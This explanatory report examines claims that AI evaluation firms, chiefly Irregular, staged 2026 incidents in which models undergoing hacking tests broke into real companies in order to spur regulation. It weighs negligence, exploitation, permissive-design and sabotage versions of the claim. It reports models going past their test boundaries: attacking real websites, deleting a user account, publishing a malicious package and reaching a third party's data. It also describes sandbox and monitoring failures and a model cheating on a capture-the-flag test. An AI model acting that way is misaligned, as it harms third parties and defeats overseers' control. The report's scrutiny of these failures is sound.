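# The accusation that AI evaluation firms stage incidents to bring about regulation

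## What AI evaluation firms do and who pays them

In 2026, AI models undergoing safety tests broke into the systems of real companies. Irregular, an outside firm, ran several of the tests. Some commentators then suggested that evaluators, or the movement that funds much AI safety work, let such failures happen or even arrange them, because visible incidents push governments to regulate.

No published evidence shows that an evaluator has staged an incident to bring about regulation. The disabled safety filters and the hacking model's live internet connection are fairly ordinary in AI evaluation, though they look damning to an outsider.

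An evaluation firm, or evaluator, is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It may be a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Developers test their own models too. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they bring in outsiders to cover a wider range of scenarios than one company could build alone and to get an independent assessment. Anthropic makes the Claude models, some of which were among the models that broke into real systems.

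### How a capability test runs

The tests behind the accusation are capability tests. They are meant to measure the most a model can do, in this case at hacking, rather than how it behaves with an ordinary customer.

The developer first supplies the model, usually before release and often with its safeguards lowered. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model and automatic filters, or classifiers, that block dangerous help. If they were all left on, an evaluator would mostly measure the safeguards and learn little about what a criminal could get from the model after bypassing them. How far the safeguards are lowered varies. Anthropic ran its models at Irregular without classifiers or the usual monitoring but left their safety training in place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can disable developers' filters itself as a trusted testing partner, according to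 its *Incident Report*. Developers still have a say. In a statement on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, which suggests that such requests already need its approval.

The evaluator then builds a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the test from real systems, and writes a task for the model. In hacking tests the task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an elaborate one, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The model had to scout the company's assets, find and use private keys, get data out of a production database and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers chose the company's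 name, and the model's instructions gave the target's addresses inside Irregular's own network.

With the filters off, limits on network access and the written instructions are most of what keeps the model within the exercise. In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, neither company controlled both. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment did have internet access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it. Irregular also says the access was unintentional. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's instructions therefore implied that any real website the model came across was part of the simulation.

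AISI controlled nearly every part of an evaluation it ran in July 2026. It set up the simulated networks, wrote the prompt, turned off the filters and deliberately opened the internet connection so that the models could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the open internet.

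Irregular also defends internet access in principle, arguing that real attackers use the internet and that some scenarios are unrealistic without it. An open connection in a hacking test is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. It may be a deliberate choice with a stated reason, or two companies may have misunderstood each other's setup. An investigator could not tell which only from a record of what the model did afterwards.

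Next, the model attempts the task many times, since it can take a different path each time. Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and a baseline model, and delivers the results in about 48 to 72 hours. AISI's July evaluation was smaller, with 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks.

Control is loosest at the next step, reviewing the logs. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. The volume of logs makes this hard, and their content arguably makes it harder, because the model's job is to attack things and existing monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate work as suspicious. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but it found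 them only in late July, when a breach at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. AISI caught its own problem within days. Nobody there was watching the test as it ran, but a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

An evaluation ends with a report to the developer. How much of it the public sees depends on the arrangement. For its first Frontier Risk Report, the nonprofit METR wrote a private report for each participating company and let the company approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but gave it no editorial control. Findings also appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Irregular timed its public account of the 2026 incidents to come after its customers' statements.

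### Who pays the evaluators

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells its services to AI developers. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. In the same announcement, it reported annual revenue in the millions and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers it works with. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) gives the company's valuation at the time as $450 million and notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer.

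Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, is in a similar position. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's own announcement of a $40 million investment round, reports more than 20 customers among AI developers and large enterprises, and citations in 11 recent system cards. Gray Swan sells protection as well as testing. Its product Shade automates red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, and its product Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while a customer's system is running.

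METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is funded mostly by donations. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and on its *Featured Research* page it says that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept significant amounts of free tokens, which let it use the companies' models without charge.

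METR also declines donations from employees of the leading AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page. Its founder, Barnes, once described a looser policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, writing that METR was open to donations from individual employees within limits and admitting that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has since acquired another conflict of interest, because AISI supports it financially and also intends to have it carry out an independent review of the July incident. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, so readers should expect the review to disclose this one.

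Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is more a research group than a testing service. It says it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the risks of AI agents that act against their developers' intentions, but does not name its funders or say whether the companies pay for the advice. The EA Forum's *Redwood Research* entry lists more than $9.4 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as of July 2022. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* page shows 2024 revenue of $22,100 and expenses of $2.92 million, so any payments from the companies to that organisation that year must have been small.

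A nonprofit can still take developers' money. FAR.AI, another nonprofit in the field, charges commercial developers market rates where practical. Its policy in *We are committed to transparency* caps that income at 10% of its annual revenue.

AISI is the main government example. According to its *About* page, it is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million of funding a year and more than 100 technical staff. AISI mentions no money from developers there, and no rule against taking it. It is closer to lawmaking than any of the private evaluators because informing policymakers is part of its job and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

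Whoever pays them, all these bodies depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Even a government institute has little power to demand it. ITPro carries a report that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the work on AI safety, as well as causes such as global health and animal welfare. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, including over $1 billion in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. It runs a fund named "Navigating Transformative AI" to help make AI safe and well governed. FAR.AI names it as a principal supporter in *FAR.AI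 Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and Redwood's early grants came from Open Philanthropy.

The accusation starts with Irregular, but the firm's published funding shows no connection to EA donors. The backers it named in 2025 were venture capital firms and technology entrepreneurs, with no philanthropies among them. METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its supporters either, though it does list pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. People at an evaluation firm could still hold strong views about regulation, but anyone who claims that EA donors were behind the Irregular incidents needs other evidence of a connection.

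### Warning shots

In AI policy, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to change opinion or policy but not catastrophic. The accusation relies on this idea to explain why evaluation firms would stage incidents.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy can agree that incidents make regulation more likely. Those who fear a catastrophe want governments to act before it happens, so they are asking legislators to spend effort on a forecast. A smaller failure gives them a real event to point to, with a victim and a date. Opponents of regulation can expect the same effect and dread it, because they think a legislature in a hurry writes broad rules and rarely goes back to narrow them. An incident anywhere in the industry may mean new obligations for every developer.

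Washington's response to the summer's breaches gives this expectation some support. According to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful models throttled or shut down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, were also summoned to meet the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. But the bill is not law, and the summons, the most pointed political reaction of those weeks, followed an incident that fits the accusation badly. This was the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which The Next Web counts among Irregular's incidents and OpenAI treats as separate from them. In that case, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, not by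 using a connection that an outside firm had left open.

Those who benefit from an incident also have little control over what the new rules will cover. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. The Next Web concluded that kill switches for models don't address the weak point, and that governments would do better to regulate the security of the evaluation firms.

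## What is alleged, by whom, and in which versions

Critics of the 2026 incidents often don't say clearly what they think the evaluators did. Some blame carelessness, others are angrier at the campaigners who took up the incidents afterwards, and a few hint that somebody wanted a model to escape. These accusations need different evidence, and the evidence for carelessness is much better than the evidence that anyone planned the incidents.

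### Four versions of the accusation

The negligence claim is that an evaluator caused an incident through carelessness. To prove it, a critic has to show that the evaluator was responsible for some part of the containment and got it wrong, that the mistake let the model out, and that a competent firm would have caught it. The critic doesn't have to prove a motive. Where two companies share the setup, as Anthropic and Irregular did, the critic also has to say how much each is to blame.

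The exploitation claim holds that advocates took a real, unplanned incident and afterwards used it to promote regulation. Public records can settle much of this, because they show who organised an open letter, who funds the organisers and when a bill appeared. It is harder to show that anyone did something wrong. Road-safety campaigners cite crashes, and few people think less of them for it. To make a serious charge, the critic must also show, for example, that the advocates misdescribed the incident or hid who was paying them.

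The permissive-design claim is that someone knowingly set up a test loosely because they would welcome a dramatic result. To prove it, a critic has to show that the designer knew the model might get out and chose the loose setup partly for that reason. The loose setup isn't proof by itself, because evaluators also leave connections open for ordinary reasons, as AISI did in July to make its test more realistic. If the designer rejected a proposal for a tighter setup, messages showing why might prove the claim.

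The sabotage claim is that an evaluator deliberately weakened safeguards or containment to cause an incident, then concealed the sabotage. In the accusation covered here, the evaluator must also have done this to bring about regulation. An employee who opened a connection to embarrass a client would also be a saboteur, but the motive would have nothing to do with AI policy.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't automatically support another. Proof of negligence even slightly weakens the case for sabotage, because a misunderstanding would explain the open connection without a plot. The exploitation claim is compatible with all the others, since advocates can use an incident however it started. It is also the claim that most easily misleads readers. A commentator may be right that certain people made good use of an incident, but readers take this as evidence of how it began.

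### An older charge against Anthropic

The accusation about motive predates the incidents. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, so he seems to have meant that Anthropic was frightening people into supporting rules that would suit it and hurt smaller rivals.

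Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared his essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The essay doesn't settle much, because Clark may be sincerely afraid and also work for a company that would gain if other people were afraid too.

Sacks later widened the charge to the movement's donors. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had paid for a global public relations campaign about "Godlike" AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential benefits as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share the concern about the risks. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that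 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge against his company.

Sacks had interests of his own, since state rules that burden startups are bad for their investors. He is a venture capitalist, and Fortune notes his close ties to Silicon Valley's venture community.

His charge didn't involve an incident, since a company or a donor can spread fear through essays and grants alone. But his theory was already circulating when the break-ins happened in 2026, and Anthropic turned out to be a client of the firm that had run several of the tests.

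### Critics who allege only carelessness

Some of the harshest criticism of Irregular makes no claim about motive. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) calls the incident an accident in its headline. Centers writes for Blaze Media, a conservative outlet whose readers might be receptive to a story about effective altruists, but he criticizes the firm for connecting its fake networks to the real internet and then refusing to share how bad the problem was.

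Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called Irregular's public post-mortem embarrassing and "full of excuses", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* and the outlet's coverage of the post-mortem.

The Record also quotes a critic, Woodward, who thought one sentence in the account was probably true as Irregular intended it but potentially misleading in context. When The Record asked whether the flaw had affected other clients, a spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and wouldn't go into details. At that point Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents. Google has since disclosed one too, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, so the question was fair. But a firm that faces possible lawsuits and has confidential clients would probably keep quiet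 whether it had made an honest mistake or done something worse.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, concedes much of this. Bloomberg reports that he blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure. The remaining dispute over negligence is mostly about how serious the error was and how much the developers are to blame for it.

### Effort's article on Irregular

The fullest case against Irregular is *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals*, published on 14 September 2026 by Effort, a news site that uses AI to search legal and financial records. The subtitle calls Irregular an "Israeli Effective Altruist firm" that "caused unsecured AI models to hack real targets".

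Most of the article's wording describes accidents. Effort refers to Irregular's "failure to secure its systems" and says that Anthropic and Irregular "incorrectly provided internet access". It reports Irregular's statement that the firm didn't know about the access, and doesn't dispute it.

In one passage that sounds worse, Effort writes that Irregular itself "gained unauthorized access, altered records and published credential-stealing packages", using the models. A reader could easily take this to mean that engineers did these things by hand. Effort then notes that felony charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, would require concrete proof of damages and intent, but it offers no proof of intent. Its account of how the incidents happened is therefore a claim of negligence, though in strong language.

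Effort adds a kind of exploitation claim, alleging that Irregular, Anthropic and their allies began a "media campaign" that promotes an apocalyptic ideology, with help from influencers paid by foundations connected to Anthropic. The article's evidence is thin. Effort names none of the influencers. It quotes one phrase each from Anthropic, Irregular, Amodei and an Associated Press headline, without showing that the news agency was allied with either company. Amodei's phrase was about the Hugging Face breach, which didn't come from Irregular's misconfigured tests.

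Effort also differs from the accusation on the campaign's aim. It says the campaign is meant to distract from the companies' own culpability, and never says it is meant to produce regulation. If anything, Effort supports legal action in response to the incidents. It suggests that in a healthier media climate lawmakers would consider acting against Irregular or its American clients, and might increase the liability of firms that instruct models to carry out cyberattacks.

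Effort's argument about blame is better. Anthropic called its model's behaviour reckless, although its own prompts had misled the model. Effort concludes that the humans bear all of the responsibility, and says real-world hacking fell to zero once Anthropic's staff told the models not to do it. The excerpt it prints to support the claim about hacking is narrower, covering only one model, Mythos 5, and one route, the upload of a malicious package. One can still accept that the companies' instructions had a lot to do with what happened without assigning the humans all of the responsibility.

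#### The founders' ties

The article's claims about effective altruism mainly concern Irregular's founders. According to Effort, Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, sits on the boards of Effective Altruism Israel and two related nonprofits, Heron and Probably Good. He co-founded Probably Good with his brother Sella. Lahav received $395,000 to start a course with Sella Nevo. Effort also says Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, funds all three nonprofits.

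Effort makes one claim about the company's own funding, that its first investor was Moskovitz's Good Ventures. If true, this is a closer connection to EA donors than the firm's funding announcement shows. But investors in a testing company ordinarily want it to keep its clients, and one who wanted it to cause a breach would have to tell someone. Effort doesn't allege that Moskovitz or anyone around him gave such an instruction. Its chart of connections shows the founders, Sella Nevo, the funders and the nonprofits, but not Irregular itself.

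These ties would be unsurprising even if nobody had done anything wrong. People who worry about dangerous AI are more likely than others to start a firm that tests for it, and effective altruists have worried about it for years. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the founders, Lahav and Nevo, met at debating championships, and that Lahav had worked in research at IBM and Nevo at Google. A chart of those ties and the founders' venture capital backers would instead show a typical Israeli technology company.

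It is also unsafe to infer the founders' aims from the movement they are close to. Effort attributes an apocalyptic ideology to Irregular and its allies, but Bloomberg reports that Lahav told an audience in London that the risk of humanity dying out this decade was "very close to zero". He said this after the incidents, when he had every reason to sound reassuring, and his estimate covers only the few years left in the decade. Still, it is a direct statement of his views, and it doesn't fit a man who would break the law to alert governments to the danger. Even if he did expect a catastrophe, the belief would only give him a possible motive, and many people who share it have never made an unauthorised network connection.

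The firm's nationality is even weaker evidence. Effort raises the concern that people and resources in Tel Aviv might be outside American oversight, although it also identifies a linked company registered in Delaware. The firm's location could matter to an investigator who wanted documents or testimony, but it has no bearing on whether anyone left the connection open on purpose.

#### Brian Chau's interests

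Effort's founder, Brian Chau, has a stake in how people interpret the incidents. In *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism*, an Infinite Loops podcast interview, he describes his earlier work in Washington as AI policy "in favor of having more AI". According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, he is the nonprofit's former executive director, and its founders came together to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, who heads an AI hardware startup and is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours rapid technological progress.

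In its founding manifesto, Alliance for the Future opposes licensing schemes for AI and says well-funded activists are pushing for dystopian restrictions. It argues that the law should punish people who misuse software and leave the software alone. Effort's article fits this position closely. If a careless firm caused the break-ins, the remedy is to hold the firm liable, whereas a model that had gone rogue would be a reason to restrict models.

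This is a reason to check Chau's work carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong, any more than the Nevo brothers' nonprofit work makes Irregular guilty. Irregular accepts the article's central fact, that its environment gave the models internet access.

Jim O'Shaughnessy, interviewing Chau on Infinite Loops, asked whether an ideologue with Effort's tools could build a persuasive but misleading story entirely from true records. Chau agreed that this was possible in theory, but thought it better than the present situation, in which people make things up, because readers can at least check a linked record. That is a fair defence of the records but not of the inference drawn from them, which is the whole dispute in Irregular's case. Confirming that a founder sits on a board doesn't show who configured the test.

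Chau also said that he dislikes the advice to assume incompetence rather than malice, since the two often go together. He was speaking generally, not about Irregular. He has a point, since proof of a blunder doesn't strictly rule out a bad motive. But someone who alleges both still needs separate evidence of the motive, and by the standard Chau sets for Effort in the same interview, a story should mark a "clear border" around what it has found. The article on Irregular does not allege intent.

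### The Stanford Review's "premeditated effort"

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper at Stanford University, makes a more elaborate exploitation claim. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI development. The premeditation it alleges must concern the response to the Hugging Face breach rather than the breach itself, because the newspaper says effective altruists "manipulated a standalone cybersecurity incident".

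The accusers start from the order of events. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed OpenAI's role in the breach on 21 July. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the breach in August, and Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace.

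A bill that appears two days after an event probably draws on ideas its sponsor already had, and an amended FRONTIER Act implies an earlier version. But people who expect a warning shot have good reason to prepare for it, just as a campaigner for flood defences might have a plan ready before the next flood. A prepared bill is therefore very weak evidence that its supporters would cause an incident, though it does show they were ready to use one.

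The Stanford Review's best evidence of coordination is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, about two weeks after the METR and Redwood report. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode AI's general counsel was among the three accounts that reposted him within 15 minutes. Somebody surely arranged publicity in advance. But newspapers often agree on release times with the people they interview, and Coxon was planning the announcement of his own resignation, which came about two months after the breach.

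Coxon did write in his announcement that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers to slow down "more viable". So at least one advocate said openly that the incident had helped his cause. This supports the part of the accusation about who benefits, though he said it after the attack.

Most of the remaining evidence is association. The newspaper traces connections between people through EA Forum accounts, past employers and shared donors, and includes a marriage and former housemates. It brings in METR and Redwood because their founders and the people who wrote the August report have such ties. But the two groups investigated the breach after it happened. The test was OpenAI's own, and the article doesn't mention Irregular. The connections, even if they are all real, give no reason to think that an evaluation firm caused an incident. They are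 more relevant to whether the August investigation was impartial, but the newspaper doesn't point to any error in the report.

It also concedes that the proposals might well reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be.

### Suspicions of a publicity stunt

Critics who suspect OpenAI of using the Hugging Face breach for its own ends mostly think it wanted money or prestige. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the story "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. In his view, the company warns that its technology is dangerous in order to suggest that it is powerful, and so deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". He traced this message back to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its full GPT-2 language model, saying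 it was too dangerous to release.

That last phrase comes close to Sacks's charge against Anthropic, but Thickstun is using it to describe how OpenAI told the story. He accepts that language models are getting good at finding security flaws and that someone can use this ability to break into systems, "as we see here".

The people quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* make the same distinction. They criticize OpenAI's conduct and its account of the breach, but despite the headline, none of them alleges that the company arranged it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, called OpenAI's statement a public relations announcement first and an admission of fault second. He also called the company "completely reckless" for reducing guardrails and running models in poor sandboxes without close enough monitoring. In effect, he accuses OpenAI of negligence and then of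 exploiting the result. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that talk of a model "going rogue" let the company avoid saying that it had botched an experiment.

Sometimes the suspicion appears only in an article's headline or subtitle. The subtitle of Sims (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*, calls the incident "either a wake-up call or a very convenient story". The article itself is a straightforward account of the breach and states that no person directed the attack. Someone who read only the subtitle would come away with a suspicion that the reporting doesn't support.

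A columnist at Stuff, a South African technology site, writes that OpenAI "has arranged a demonstration" of how dangerous its technology is. He says at the start that none of his speculation is factual, and later that there is no evidence for any of it. The supposed motive is funding. He argues that investors were losing interest and that a frightening but nearly harmless break-in gave them a new reason to invest.

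His evidence is weak because it rests on timing. He notes that in 2024 OpenAI described a model cheating on a capture-the-flag test shortly before it announced a $6.6 billion funding round, and that a payment from the investor SoftBank was due on 1 October 2026. But he also says the payment was part of a deal that closed in March, so a breach in July can hardly have secured it. OpenAI raises money so often that almost any incident will fall close to a funding event. The columnist also thinks AI companies had played down the dangers until the breach, while Thickstun thinks OpenAI had been advertising them since 2019. If Thickstun is right, there was no sudden change in marketing for a staged breach to explain.

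The permissive-design claim has surfaced online about the same breach, as a question and without evidence. On this view, OpenAI could have given its agents generous tools and ways to communicate because impressive behaviour would be useful to the company, without anyone scripting what happened next. This is more plausible than a staged attack, since it requires no conspiracy and perhaps not even a fully conscious decision. But the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that fetched software packages, as Sims describes, and a designer hoping for an escape couldn't have relied on that. Someone could still have been lax about monitoring because a surprise would be welcome, and only internal records would show that.

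### Whether anyone alleges sabotage

No journalist, official or researcher of standing appears to have accused a particular evaluation firm outright of sabotage, meaning that it deliberately opened a connection or disabled a safeguard so that a model would do harm and governments would respond. The Stuff column comes closest, but it is about a developer supposedly motivated by money, and the columnist disowns the theory as he presents it.

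A reader can still assemble the claim from separate published pieces, but they concern different people with different aims. Effort blames a firm, The Stanford Review alleges a premeditated campaign, and Sacks supplies a motive. OpenAI would gain little from frightening investors into funding it if the result were a government-mandated slowdown, and Irregular, which sells tests to developers, has no obvious use for a campaign against its customers' plans. Nobody has published evidence that Irregular left the connection open on the campaign's behalf, which the combined claim would require.

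## The Irregular tests: what went wrong and what is known about intent

Most of the public account of Irregular's failed tests comes from companies with reason to protect themselves. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July 2026, then added a fourth and withdrew part of its first explanation on 9 September. OpenAI described its own case in a few paragraphs on 4 August, Meta issued short statements, and Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August. None of them released Irregular's configuration records or internal messages, which would be the best evidence of anyone's intent. But the accounts overlap enough to reconstruct the fault, and some of the conflicts between them are relevant to the accusation.

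### An open connection and a real company's name

OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, received a message saying that they had no internet access, although Irregular's machines did have it. In nearly all runs the mismatch made no difference, because the model stayed with the target inside Irregular's network. Problems usually arose when a model couldn't reach or break into that target and looked for another way to get the flag.

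Most of the runs that went wrong did so because the supposedly fictional company in the malicious-employee exercise had a name that matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty with its assigned target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

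Other developers' models made the same mistake. OpenAI says its model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta told its model to hack a fictitious company and the model broke into a real one with the same name. Irregular says this case involved "a few" of its customers and that different models went after the domain, so models from rival developers probably attacked the same company. Claude found accounts there that looked like leftovers from a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them. Bloomberg reported a disclosure by Google as well, so at least four developers have now disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests.

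Anthropic's other three incidents were unrelated to the name. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials that the model used to get into the firm's database.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also got into a third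 party's machine, where it read one person's personal information.

Anthropic's count therefore rose from three incidents in six runs to four incidents in seven. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Unrelated mistakes at two companies are some evidence of rushed, careless work rather than a plan. Irregular missed the name clash, a target disappeared in the middle of a run, and Anthropic's abort command failed. A saboteur at Irregular would have needed only the open connection and would have had no control over Anthropic's software. Still, these mistakes don't prove that whoever opened the connection did so by accident.

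### When the incidents happened and when anyone noticed

In July, Anthropic dated its earliest incident to April. The fourth incident happened in January, so Irregular's environment had a route to the internet about six months before anyone reported it. Anthropic says the model in January used the same route that the research model used later. In a letter to Amodei, Representative Greg Casar (2026) dates the research model's incident to June. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that a spokesperson confirmed the Meta breach on 5 August.

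| Incidents | Happened | Noticed | Passed on | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Anthropic told the affected party after finding it; no date given | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | From April; one in June | 23–24 July | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | No date given | By 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
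| Meta | No date given | No date given | No date given | 5 August |

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

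This order of events is hard to reconcile with a plan to alarm the public. A staged incident can't help bring about regulation until somebody finds it, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Irregular ran the environment and could have announced a discovery whenever publicity would have been most useful. An accuser might reply that a saboteur would leave the discovery to someone else to avoid drawing attention to himself. But he would then have depended on a client to look, and Anthropic missed one of the four incidents even when it was looking.

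Anthropic missed that incident because its first review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though it covered only Anthropic's models.

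The long delay is strong evidence of negligence. A run of at least ten hours leaves plenty of time for an alarm to go off and for somebody to stop the test. Anthropic says checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Those are basic precautions for a test in which a model practises breaking into computers.

Irregular had limited capacity for such checks. Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45, a small team for its volume of tests and short deadlines. This helps explain why nobody caught the problem, but a firm is still negligent if it takes on more dangerous tests than it can supervise.

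In a question that matters more for intent, Casar asked in his letter whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected traffic leaving the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to Casar, Anthropic didn't address this in its reply of 24 August. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

The permissive-design claim would become more plausible if an Irregular employee saw the traffic in the spring and left the connection open, though the employee might not have understood what the traffic meant. Casar notes that one of OpenAI's teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, before the Hugging Face attack, and that nobody escalated it.

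### What the companies misunderstood

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which are slightly different explanations. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, which can be one engineer's mistake alone, while a misunderstanding implies that the two companies had different ideas about what the setting was or was supposed to be.

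Irregular's account is consistent with either possibility, since in its post-mortem the company calls the access unintentional but defends internet access in principle. The first lesson it lists is to create a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup and assumptions with the customer, which suggests that the earlier process left important settings unstated.

Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, which draws on an interview with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, makes this even less clear. It explains that the firm sometimes enables internet access deliberately, then says "that same access" created the vulnerability. The phrase is the reporter's, not Nevo's, so it is weak evidence of what happened.

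This could have happened innocently in at least two ways. An engineer may have tried to seal the environment and failed, or may have opened the connection for an exercise that needed it and then left it open for clients who had never asked for it. The second possibility would interest an accuser more, because somebody at Irregular would once have known about the connection, but forgetting to close it after a legitimate test would still only be careless.

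Anthropic says that neither company knew of the problem. It can speak with authority about its own staff, but it has to rely partly on Irregular for what Irregular's staff knew. The two companies investigated together, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it ruled out prior knowledge at Irregular.

OpenAI says it also expected the tests to be isolated from the internet, so a misunderstanding with Anthropic alone is an unlikely explanation. Two clients could each have misread Irregular's documentation, but a simpler explanation is that Irregular reused a faulty environment for several customers. A Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently" let the model reach the internet.

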